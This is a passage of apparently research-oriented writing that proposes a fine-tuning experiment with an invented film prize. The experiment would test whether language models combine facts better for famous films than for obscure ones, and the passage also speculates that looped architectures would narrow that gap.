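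Higher accuracy on famous films would not confirm any of this, because famous films also have more shortcuts. A better test would follow the Scala experiment. A researcher could invent a prize, so that no existing text links it to a director, and fine-tune a model on sentences that award it to 50 famous and 50 obscure films. The test would include only films whose directors the model can name from the title. If practice matters, the model should be better at naming a winner's director without being given the title when the film is famous, like Farrelly's *Green Book*, than when it is obscure, like Lloyd's *Cavalcade*. If it does equally well on both groups, the limits found with invented facts probably don't apply to facts from pretraining.

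A looped model should show a smaller gap, since reusing layers let the small model combine facts that appeared only on their own in its training data. GPT-6 Astra, which Fortune reported to be looped, would be a good model to compare with an ordinary transformer, although outsiders would need permission to fine-tune it.
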